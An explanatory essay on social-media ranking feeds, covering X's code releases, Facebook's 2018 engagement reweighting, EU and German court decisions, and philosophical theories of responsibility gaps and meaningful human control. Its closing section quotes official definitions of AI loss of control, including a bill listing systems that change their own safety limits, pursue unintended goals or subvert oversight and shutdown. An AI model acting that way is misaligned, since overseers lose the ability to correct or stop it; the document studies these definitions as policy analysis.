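Those who blame opacity want more audits like this one, preferably by people the firm does not pay. Outsiders can set up fake accounts to see what a feed shows them, or run experiments on volunteers. Bocconi University describes one such experiment, carried out without X's involvement. In 2023, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 of X's active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. The ranked feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction.

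Bekavac and Mayer point out that such methods can reveal what a system does but not why. Reading the code might help explain why, but researchers have seldom had the chance. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 auditing studies in which only one team had read source code, for news apps.

Users could also get explanations of what they see. In *Regulating high-reach AI*, Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024) call transparency towards users horizontal and transparency towards regulators and researchers vertical. They consider vertical transparency more important because one person cannot see effects that appear only across millions of people. For example, a Canadian Twitter user in 2020 could not have discovered the gap between the parties from their own feed.

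The European Union's Digital Services Act requires both kinds. Article 27 makes platforms state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Other duties apply only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling (Article 38). They must also assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections, public health and minors, among other things (Articles 34 and 35). The Act lists the design of recommender systems as one source of risk. Under Article 40, regulators can demand an explanation of how a system works, and researchers vetted by the authorities can obtain non-public data. The article does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer think nothing in it rules code out.

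European legislators evidently did not expect transparency alone to be enough, because two of these duties go further than the opacity view would require. Article 38 gives users an alternative they can switch to, and Article 35 obliges the firm to act on what it finds.

Enforcement against X has so far produced one large fine, which did not concern ranking. In July 2024 the European Commission preliminarily found that X's blue checkmark was deceptive, because it looked like proof of identity but anyone could buy it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over the checkmark, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. The last matters most here because audits depend on such data. The Commission has also opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok, X's language model, which now plays a part in the feed. Söderlund and colleagues stress that the Act's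 effect depends on how the authorities use it.

### What X published and what it left out

X has gone further than the law requires by publishing code, so it is a good test of what disclosure can do. At the first release in March 2023, Musk wrote that anyone interested could now determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". CSMaP found that the release lacked key parameters, the model's learned weights and the data.

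X made only two substantive updates to that code, in July 2023 and September 2025, although Musk had said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. PPC Land reported that in January 2026 he promised a new version with monthly releases. The developer nisalrenuja (2026) dates the new version to 20 January and its next major update to 15 May. The ranking weights followed in August.

Bekavac and Mayer audited the version from September 2025, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to what produced it. Thirteen times, this led to something X had not released. For instance, Grok can label posts as spam, "slop" or low quality, and the code includes filters and scores that use such labels, but X did not publish the prompts or define the terms. The code also had 30 ranking weights, all set to zero, with the real values stored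 elsewhere. An extra check kept them from reporting another 36 missing values, which belonged to old code the feed no longer used.

X has since closed some of these gaps, including the missing weights, but others are harder to close. In 2023, if an author paid for a blue check, the code multiplied their post's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone who could read code could find that rule and object to it. By 2025 the multipliers no longer ran, but the ranking model received the author's blue-check status as one of its inputs. That status might raise a post's score a lot, a little or not at all. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, argued similarly that in the January 2026 release, biases had moved from the readable code into the trained model. The firm still decides what goes into the model, but outsiders can no longer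 tell from the code how those choices affect a post's score.

The releases had some use. Li and Gao used the 2023 code to simulate the feed and test ways of reducing the reach of tweets that linked to unreliable websites. Changing the weights did little, and in some cases made the problem worse. They succeeded with a rule that held a tweet back unless the model predicted it would get enough replies and quotes. Li and Gao treat replies and quotes as signs of thought because they take more effort than a like.

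The result comes from a simulation, and its definition of thoughtfulness is loose. In the two-post feed, the outsiders' rule would hold back the helpful post A before the provoking post B, because B attracts more replies. Still, the outsiders found a specific part of the design to argue about, which they could hardly have done without the code. X can still ignore them, and the published code has changed very little for users who dislike the feed.

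### When seeing does not help

In *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether users feel more in control when they know how a feed works. The 161 participants used versions of a recommender that differed in how much it explained and how much users could change. Explanation alone did not give people a sense of agency, and may have left them feeling less powerful than people who simply saw the recommendations. Explanation combined with controls did increase their sense of agency, especially when the controls directly affected what they saw.

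*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) reports interviews with people who had tried an experimental interface. Participants reported more trust and a stronger feeling of control when they could both watch the recommendations being made and influence them. A sense of agency is not the same as control, as Stray and colleagues warned, but the experiment counts against the hope that transparency alone will satisfy users.

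An argument by the philosopher Bram Vaassen may help explain these results. He argues that opaque algorithms can undermine people's autonomy by hiding ways they could affect the outcome. For example, a job applicant rejected by a hiring program might do better next time if they knew what had counted against them. On this account, an explanation gives people control when it shows them something they can do. An explanation of a feed often doesn't, because the user cannot change the weights.

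Even good controls take skill to use. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, argues that people must learn to express their goals and values as settings, which takes more than a general understanding of algorithms. A user who wants "less anger but still some argument" would have to decide how much weight to give replies.

Users, regulators and engineers can answer different questions about a feed.

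| Question | Users | Regulators and vetted researchers | The firm's engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a reply count? | Yes at X, since August 2026 | Regulators can demand an answer | Yes |
| Why did this post come first for me? | No | Partly, with the model's predictions for that user | Partly, since they have the predictions but may not know why the model made them |
| Does the feed favour one party? | No | Yes, with enough data or a large experiment | Yes, if they measure it |
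| Why does it favour that party? | No | Seldom | Not always, as Twitter found |

The opacity view fits engineers best, because they can act on what they learn. Often their only obstacle is a lack of knowledge, at least when a measurement also reveals the cause. Regulators can act too, but slowly and through a firm that may resist. Users can learn a good deal and still only be able to switch feeds or leave.

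Even for engineers, opacity can explain an unwanted result only until they learn of it. The research on ragebait at X, for example, has been public since August 2026. If X's feed still favours ragebait a year after that, it will be hard to blame a lack of information. Either the engineers will have failed to find a repair whose drawbacks the firm accepts, or the firm will have decided to tolerate the feed as it is.

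## The view that the firm chose or tolerated them

Some critics would not wait a year to conclude that X tolerates ragebait. They regard a bad result as a firm's decision if the firm could have foreseen it, heard about it from its own staff and made money from it. In their view, describing the problem as loss of control or opacity excuses the firm, because the first makes it sound like a victim of its own software and the second makes it sound innocent.

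This view existed before 2021 but became much more popular that year, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked many internal documents. She told the British Parliament that "anger and hate is the easiest way to grow on Facebook" (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Washington Post).

### Why opacity may be no excuse

Joshua Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argued that before a firm releases a system, someone must decide that it is fit for some purpose, and others can ask for that person's reasons. An advertising company may be unable to tell why a particular person saw a particular advert, but it pays for the system because it knows that the adverts attract clicks, and it could measure other effects in the same way. If it can't account for those effects, Kroll thinks this is usually because of how it chose to build and test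 the system. He also rejects complexity as an excuse, since aircraft are complex and their makers still give firm guarantees of safety.

Kroll also objects to treating software's harms as unforeseeable, which he says "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors cannot foresee every outcome, but we still punish those who fall below a standard of care. He adds that some people foresee more than others, so activists and scholars of journalism might have expected fake news on social media long before programmers did, and a company can consult them.

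The comparison with aircraft is weaker than the one with doctors, because publishers change their posts to exploit the design of a feed, which has no equivalent in the flow of air over a wing. Kroll himself says that demanding perfect foresight "puts too much faith in engineering". His argument works best as a claim about what firms ought to check.

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests why firms check so little. He thinks Facebook's engineers followed two principles. One was that the company should not favour any kind of content, apart from acting against harmful posts. The other was that the algorithm knows best, so if users want more of something, the algorithm will detect it in the data. An engineer who accepts both needs no opinion about what ought to do well in the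 feed. But the firm chose this design, and it favours whoever is best at provoking a response.

Narayanan doesn't attribute everything to profit, since bad press has hurt the platforms and some of their staff have tried to do better. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, gives profit more weight. She compares feeds to cars, whose safest design is not always the most profitable, and says social media companies' business models drive their designs. But she acknowledges that "we don't yet know exactly how to make social media safer". This matters for the third view because a firm cannot have rejected a fix that nobody has found.

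### Four cases and how to tell them apart

Profiting from a result does not show that a firm wanted it. Narayanan's example is online adverts that feature earwax or toenail fungus. He thinks the software is almost certainly just maximising clicks, though it is easy to imagine that someone enjoys disgusting people. If one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the system records a success and does not count the people who left the page in disgust.

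Critics therefore need a way to tell whether a firm chose an algorithm's behavior or whether it was an accident. There are four cases, and someone could test for each using the firm's records.

| Case | Test |
|---|---|
| Intended | Would the firm have called the change a failure if this result had not appeared? |
| Foreseen and accepted | Did someone with the power to change the design expect the result, or learn of it, and carry on? |
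| Foreseeable but not looked for | Would a check that the firm could afford, and that competent people would have made, have revealed it? |
| Unforeseeable | Would the result have escaped every such check? |

The test for a foreseeable result that the firm did not look for follows Kroll's idea of software malpractice. He writes that a mistake is malpractice only if more responsible behaviour would have avoided the bad outcome. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out what responsible behaviour requires.

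Foreseeing harm requires more than the usual live experiment. Narayanan points out that comparing users with and without a change can't detect harm to society as a whole. If a new feed makes national politics nastier, it does so for both groups, and the comparison shows no difference. A firm whose change passed all its experiments may therefore still have missed a foreseeable harm, which it could have found by reading a sample of popular posts or asking publishers what they planned to do.

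A result that nobody could have foreseen at launch becomes one the firm has accepted if the firm later learns of it, has a fix available and doesn't use it. A warning from a junior analyst shows that the firm could have known about a result, but the firm has accepted the result only if the warning reached someone who could act on it.

### Facebook's change of 2018

Haugen's documents make it possible to apply these tests to Facebook (now Meta) in unusual detail.

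In late 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook than they used to. Rachel Metz reported for CNN Business that in December the company quickly made a plan to rank posts by a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It had already begun to count each emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as five likes, although it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". According to Merrill and Oremus, when an employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, a colleague replied, "It's possible."

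On 11 January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that Facebook's News Feed would put posts from friends, family and groups before those from businesses and the media, as Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it “good for people”* (2018) reported that night. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, told publishers that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach, in effect signalling what the new feed would reward. In April, Mosseri's *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed* (2018) described the aim as "connecting with people" rather than "consuming media in isolation".

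*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), in the Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account of what followed. Zuckerberg said he wanted to improve users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. Another reason, given in internal memos and training videos, was to reverse the fall in comments and other engagement. The two aims are compatible, because people can spend less time on a site and still comment more.

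MSI was a weighted sum like the ones that LinkedIn and X use, adjusted for how close the people involved were. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. If the two-post feed used these weights and counted each reply as a significant comment, the helpful post A would score 0.40 and the provoking post B would score 1.54.

The change worked as a business measure. In tests that August, the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose, while time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But in surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive posts were going viral while articles on animals and self-care struggled. One BuzzFeed list about things white people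 say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, but Facebook's own data scientists cited his complaint in a memo that warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Other European parties told the company that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the site. Outsiders could see part of the pattern too. A 2019 report summarised by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages.

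Staff began to propose fixes. One data scientist wanted to limit reshares that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. From July 2019, others proposed giving less weight to the "angry", "wow" and "haha" reactions, which appeared more often on toxic posts and misinformation. At the last minute, the company dropped the plan to do this worldwide, and a similar proposal failed later that year. A staff member wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution won out" because the company had chosen not to treat one emotion differently from another.

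Meanwhile, one of Facebook's existing safeguards was partly failing. It halved the scores of posts that Facebook's software judged to be bad. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even after being halved, a score that high was enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

In spring 2020 Facebook did adopt one fix. Until then, it had boosted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote in April that he was open to testing this, but added, "We wouldn't launch if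 there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

In 2020 Facebook also cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Narayanan reports that it also cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but still weighted comments far above everything else. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests of a feed that would put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

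Facebook rejected the newspapers' conclusions. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), Facebook's head of global affairs, wrote that it was "just plain false" to say the company deliberately ignored inconvenient research. He accused the Journal of picking quotations to suit its case, and said that some proposed fixes had drawbacks worse than the problem. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that political divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

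### Which case fits each stage

| Stage | Case |
|---|---|
| More comments and reactions, 2018 | Intended |
| Less time on the site and less traffic for publishers, 2018 | Foreseen and accepted |
| Angrier posts after the launch, 2018 | Foreseeable but not looked for |
| Parties changing their policies to suit the feed, by 2019 | Perhaps unforeseeable |
| Bad posts staying on top because scores had no limit, until 2019 | Foreseeable but not looked for |
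| Keeping the weight on angry reactions after the 2019 research | Foreseen and accepted |
| Refusing to extend the reshare repair if it reduced MSI, April 2020 | Foreseen and accepted |

Nothing in the documents suggests that Facebook intended the anger. If people had commented more and stayed friendly, nobody at the company would have called the change a failure.

The launch is the hardest stage to classify. A member of staff had already warned about controversial posts, which could mean that the company accepted the risk, but the warning was about emoji reactions and it isn't clear that anyone who approved MSI had seen it. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, instead told the Journal that the platform had grown too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. His explanation may well be true of the Polish party's strategy or of parties changing their policies,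 but it is less convincing about the general pattern. Mosseri understood the new incentive well enough to explain it to publishers, and Facebook could easily have read a sample of the posts that drew the most comments.

The critics' best evidence is the decision made at a meeting in April 2020. Zuckerberg knew what the repair was for, his staff had evidence that it worked on two topics, and he said what he would not give up for it. Clegg's point about trade-offs does not weaken this reading, because someone has to decide whether a trade-off is worth making. Clegg may be right that the company sometimes decided well, and he is right that leaked quotations can mislead, but he did not mention this meeting.

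The angry reaction is a more mixed case. The company knew from its own research that angry reactions were much more common on toxic posts, and it kept their weight for at least another year. When it finally cut the weight to zero, users were as active as before. The company chose to keep the weight, but it seems not to have known how little removing it would affect user activity.

### What courts have decided

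A German court has held Google responsible for statements that nobody at the company chose to make. In January 2026, two Munich publishers found that AI Overviews, the summaries a language model writes above Google's search results, linked them to scams and subscription traps. The overviews appeared in response to a search for a company's name and the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The model had confused the publishers with other companies.

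Google argued that it was automatically displaying other people's information and could be liable only after someone had told it of an obvious violation. It also pointed to bad reviews of the publishers online and said that the text had since changed through machine learning. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled that the overviews were Google's own content, so Google was directly liable for them and the legal protections for hosts and search engines did not apply. The court issued a preliminary injunction against repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

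PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the judges' reasons: the overviews use their own wording, they contain claims that are in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave the people they harm without a remedy. The judges also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). Google said it would appeal, so the ruling is not final.

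The ruling decides whose statement it was, but not whether Google foresaw it. German law lets a court order someone to stop a violation without proof of fault. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes the judges describing an AI's opinion as "the result of an algorithm" rather than anyone's conviction.

By the four tests, nobody at Google foresaw these particular accusations. But the company foresaw and accepted that some overviews would be false, since it defended the feature by saying that the overwhelming majority were accurate. Techdirt notes that AI answers can't all be made correct, and that Google might have to remove the feature in Germany if higher courts agree with the Munich court. Google would then be liable for statements that it could fully prevent only by ending the service.

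The main US cases concern how Meta designed its products. In 2023, 29 states sued the company, alleging that it had built endless scrolling, notifications and recommendation algorithms specifically to maximise the time children spent on its apps (TechSpot, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial*, 2026). If that is true, Meta intended children to spend long hours on its apps. Any damage to their health would be a further result, which Meta may have accepted or never looked for. Clegg maintained in 2021 that researchers had not settled how social media affects well-being.

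Meta lost verdicts in social media addiction cases in March 2026. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) accused the company of putting growth before safety, but warned people who welcomed the verdicts to think about what they were cheering for.

On 26 August, Meta settled the claims of 47 states by agreeing to pay up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to court records cited in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026). In October, it settled with a teenager during the trial of her claim that its apps were addictive by design and had damaged her mental health, according to *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (Claims Journal, 2026).

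Unlike a verdict, a settlement is not a finding, however large the sum, so the states' claims remain allegations. The August deal came before Zuckerberg was due to testify to the jury, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). He could have been asked under oath what he knew and when, which is what the test for a foreseen and accepted result requires.

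### Responsible for a feed it cannot steer

Critics can hold a firm fully responsible for its feed and still accept that the firm lost control of it. Similarly, a driver who lets his brakes wear out and then cannot stop on a hill has lost control of his car, but he is still fully to blame for the crash because he lost control through his own neglect.

Narayanan's account of Facebook fits the driver well. He thinks engineers have "very little" control over the effects of their recommendation algorithms, and that those at Facebook "left themselves with so little control". He suspects that when they cut the weight of reshares in 2020 but kept the weight of comments high, they helped divisive posts again, since such posts attract comments. No leaked document confirms this. If he is right, they were trying to stop promoting divisive posts but had too few ways to do it, because of how they and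 their predecessors had designed the feed.

But the comparison doesn't fit everything Facebook did. In April 2020 it had a fix that worked on two subjects, and its chief executive would not extend it if that meant a material loss of MSI. Early in 2021, it trained a model to demote the kind of posts that users called "bad for the world". The model worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker version. Facebook had not lost control in either case, because it had a working fix and chose to limit its use to protect engagement.

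The third view answers the question in some cases and replaces it with one about blame in others. It answers the question when a firm knew of a result and had a repair that worked. Neither loss of control nor opacity explains such a result, because the firm could see it and fix it.

On this view, a firm that failed to look is to blame for its own ignorance. But its engineers are still ignorant, and someone still has to find out whether they can repair the feed. If nobody could have foreseen the result, the firm did not choose it, and some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which no one can fairly be blamed.

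Whether a firm is choosing the result affects what governments should do. If it is, making it publish its code will change little unless the publicity hurts it, but a large fine might change its mind. If it never looked at the result, a fine may persuade it to start looking but will not help its engineers work out which weight to change.

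## Views and official definitions that treat control as a matter of degree

A firm can have much more control over its feed than its users have but much less than it would like, so there may be no simple yes or no answer to whether it has lost control. Philosophers and governments have both tried to settle how much control is enough. Philosophers were mostly concerned with responsibility, since it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not control. Governments needed to decide which failures AI companies must prevent or report. Their standards differ so much that the same feed can meet one and fail another.

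### Harm with nobody to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only to the extent that they control it. For example, we blame the person who lit a candle if it burns down a house, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode and the owner could not have prevented it.

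Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not program that decision and could not have predicted it. It also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly responsible for everything they do, and he called this a responsibility gap. He thought society could not realistically give up the machines, so it would have to deal with the gap through morals and laws.

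In his account, programmers lose control by degrees. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct any error, but one who trains a neural network can only test it from outside, and if the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. At each step, the programmer passes some control to the machine and its surroundings. Programmers of feeds such as LinkedIn's, which learn every day from what members do, have already given up some of this control.

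But the lift is an imperfect comparison for a feed. The executive is complaining about one decision, and Matthias argued that statistics don't help with that, because even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, this one may still fail. People who complain about a quarrelsome feed are complaining about the overall pattern, which its engineers can measure even if they can't predict which reply will turn nasty. Matthias's argument may therefore excuse a firm for a single post but not for the pattern.

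Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias described only one kind of gap, in culpability, and traced it to the wrong source. They add three others: people who work with an opaque system may be unable to explain their own decisions to each other, citizens may get no explanation from a public agency, and designers may not notice or care that they have a duty to prevent harm. Large organisations could leave nobody to blame long before neural networks, because many people each contributed a little. Facebook's staff, for example, chose the points in its "meaningful social interactions" formula themselves. If nobody there was clearly to blame for the angrier posts that followed, the way the company divided its work explains this at least as well as machine learning does.

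### Tracking and tracing

In debates about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and hoped it would also apply to civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

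They thought control required more than a person's involvement. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but controls almost nothing. They drew on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which requires that an action come from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may see good reason to help someone in the street but be unable to leave his house. His behaviour comes from his own mind, but it does not respond properly to his reasons.

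They derived two conditions from this theory, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The test is what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Its results were good, but it relied only on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the background rather than the animal.

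The two-post feed has a similar fault. Its team raised the reply weight to 10 because it wanted good conversation. A third post, Post C, might ask people what household repairs they have managed themselves and start a friendly argument. If the model predicts the same likes and replies for Post C as for the provocative Post B, both score 0.54. The feed cannot distinguish the conversation the team wanted from a quarrel, so it is tracking replies, much as the program tracked snow.

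The team could improve this by predicting hostile replies and giving them a negative weight:

score = p(like) + 10 × p(reply) − 12 × p(hostile reply)

If the chance of a hostile reply is 0.04 for B, 0.002 for C and zero for the helpful Post A, then C scores 0.516, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.06. The ranking now depends partly on what the team cares about.

A feed can meet the tracking condition to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how accurately the model predicts hostility. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking in cars the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that learning systems will be imperfect and say people may have to set a reasonable threshold for each use. They would expect a hospital robot to respond better to signs of distress than a shop robot. They also point out that designers can change the surroundings instead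 of the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes if they are unsafe near cyclists. A platform that closed replies on its most heated topics would be doing something similar.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The usual example is a drunk driver, who cannot control the car properly when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

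At least one person must meet both halves of this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so it is not under meaningful human control.

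A feed can meet either condition without meeting the other. The original two-post feed fails tracking because it treats B and C alike. But it meets tracing if one of its engineers knows that a high reply weight ranks provocative posts higher and accepts that users may blame her for it. The version that penalises hostile replies does better at tracking. Suppose, though, that an automatic search chose the weight of −12 and the person who built the hostility model has left. The ranking team thinks the safety team is responsible for the tone of the feed, while the safety team overestimates the hostility model. This feed responds to the right reasons but fails tracing.

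Neither condition requires good intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander has meaningful control of a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war if she knows this and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what she wants, and she is clearly to blame. By the same reasoning, a firm can have full control of a feed that provokes quarrels if it wants replies of any kind and knows that it will get quarrels. Users may object that the feed ignores their reasons. The theory does not specify whose reasons a system should track, so people who disagree about whose reasons count may also disagree about whether the system is under control.

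*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed whose reasons mattered. Reasons often do not establish that one option is best. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find neither better without thinking them exactly equal. Kozlovski argues that existing versions of the tracking condition do not specify what a system should do in such cases.

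Feeds constantly have to rank posts that are hard to compare, such as one that helps one person mend a washing machine and one that starts a friendly argument among twenty. The formula always produces an order. Here it puts the argument first, by 0.516 to 0.20, but that gap comes from the weights and not from any fact about which post is better. Kozlovski's objection does not support ranking Post B higher, since most people would put it last, but it does suggest that the tracking test can identify bad rankings more easily than it can show that a ranking is right.

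Kozlovski also points out that the tracing condition leaves "understand" vague, so that it can suit different kinds of system. Many engineers would meet the condition if they only had to know how a feed usually behaves, but probably none would if they had to know why their network makes each prediction.

### A gap in control instead of responsibility

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something that an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human being for it. They argue that this is a contradiction:

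1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. Therefore, if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's argument depends on using "fitting" in a sense that always implies a reason to blame. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could use the word more loosely and say that a victim's anger is fitting even though there is nobody to direct it at, in which case the argument would fail at its first step.

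Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people think they see gaps. Sometimes the harm was an accident and no one was to blame. In other cases, people have looked only at those closest to the harm and missed others who were indirectly to blame. A self-driving car has no driver to blame for a crash, but its engineers may have been negligent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply the same reasoning to a worry in a 2019 Council of Europe study that social media companies had found a way to use power without responsibility. People who set up software to do wrong so that they can escape blame are to blame for setting it up.

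They also reject the argument that someone must be to blame for a machine's act because a human who did the same thing would be. They say that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and that we do not think something is missing when nobody blames the child.

They grant that opaque algorithms make it harder to assign blame, but see this only as an obstacle to finding the right person. This describes an outsider's position well. Journalists could not tell who at Facebook knew what until Frances Haugen leaked its documents, but their lack of knowledge did not make anyone there less responsible.

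But opacity can also change who is to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves say that people are blameworthy only for what they knew or should have known. Kozlovski retells a case in which a manager called Herbert rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited program. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think that it isn't. We know what he did, and his ignorance still excuses him. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could answer that the people who built or accredited the program may be to blame instead, and that if they were not at fault either, the rejection was a blameless mistake. This answer is consistent, but it means that opacity sometimes excuses people as well as making it harder to tell who is to blame.

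Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a control gap. An agent has one if its actual causal control "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Machines generally lack this ability, so their makers should get them to act as if they had it. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he sets off, even if he gets home safely, because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes has no control gap.

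By this standard, the two-post feed has a control gap if its quarrels create an unacceptable risk of harm. A few insults about washing machines probably don't, but the same formula might if it ranked political news in a country close to civil war. Companies can have control gaps too, since Veluwenkamp and Hindriks count organisations as agents. They mention a firm that has grown so fast that its management structure is out of date. If warnings never reach anyone who can act on them, such a firm can't respond to them properly, even if all its employees mean well.

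This may be what happened when Facebook launched its new ranking in 2018. It does not fit the April 2020 decision about the reshare repair, because the request for it did reach Mark Zuckerberg.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to close control gaps: making the agent capable of moral judgement, giving people meaningful control over it, building in safety barriers, or restricting where and how it operates. For a feed, a limit on how fast a post can spread would be a barrier, and a law against ranking political posts by replies would be a restriction. Both reduce how much control the firm needs, because less can go wrong.

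Critics took this account to mean that a machine becomes acceptable once it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that machines may have to meet a higher standard, but they do not explain how to find the acceptable level of risk. For self-driving cars, regulators can start from the accident rate of human drivers. Feeds have no such starting point, because no person has ever sorted posts for a billion people by hand.

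### Four official texts

Government definitions mostly concern danger rather than blame. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition of loss of control but found none. Other industries use the phrase too differently to provide one. In road safety, it can mean that a car departs from its driver's intended path, perhaps for only a second. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost piece of radioactive material.

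The European Union's code of practice defines loss of control as the risk that people will become unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code is a voluntary guide to the EU's AI Act, released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Losing any one of the three abilities is enough, because the definition uses the word "or". A company that could switch a model off at any time would still have lost control of it if it could not reliably direct it. The word "reliably" broadens the definition further, since a model that usually obeys may still be unreliable. The definition does not require the failure to be large or lasting.

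The International AI Safety Report, which experts from many countries write for policymakers, set a much higher bar for loss of control in its 2025 edition. It required that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A system that had escaped its owner but obeyed a thief would not qualify, and neither would a failure that people know how to reverse.

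Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took another approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that they introduced in 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any of which would be enough:

- acting against its instructions or programming
- departing from rules that its designers or operators set
- changing its rules or safety limits without permission
- operating beyond its intended scope
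- pursuing goals "different from those intended"
- subverting oversight or attempts to shut it down
- otherwise behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

Only the last item mentions harm. Read literally, the bill would cover a system that exceeded its intended scope without hurting anyone. Of the four texts, the bill comes closest to the usual complaint about feeds, because it refers to what the designers intended. But it does not make clear whether that means the objective they wrote down or the result they hoped for.

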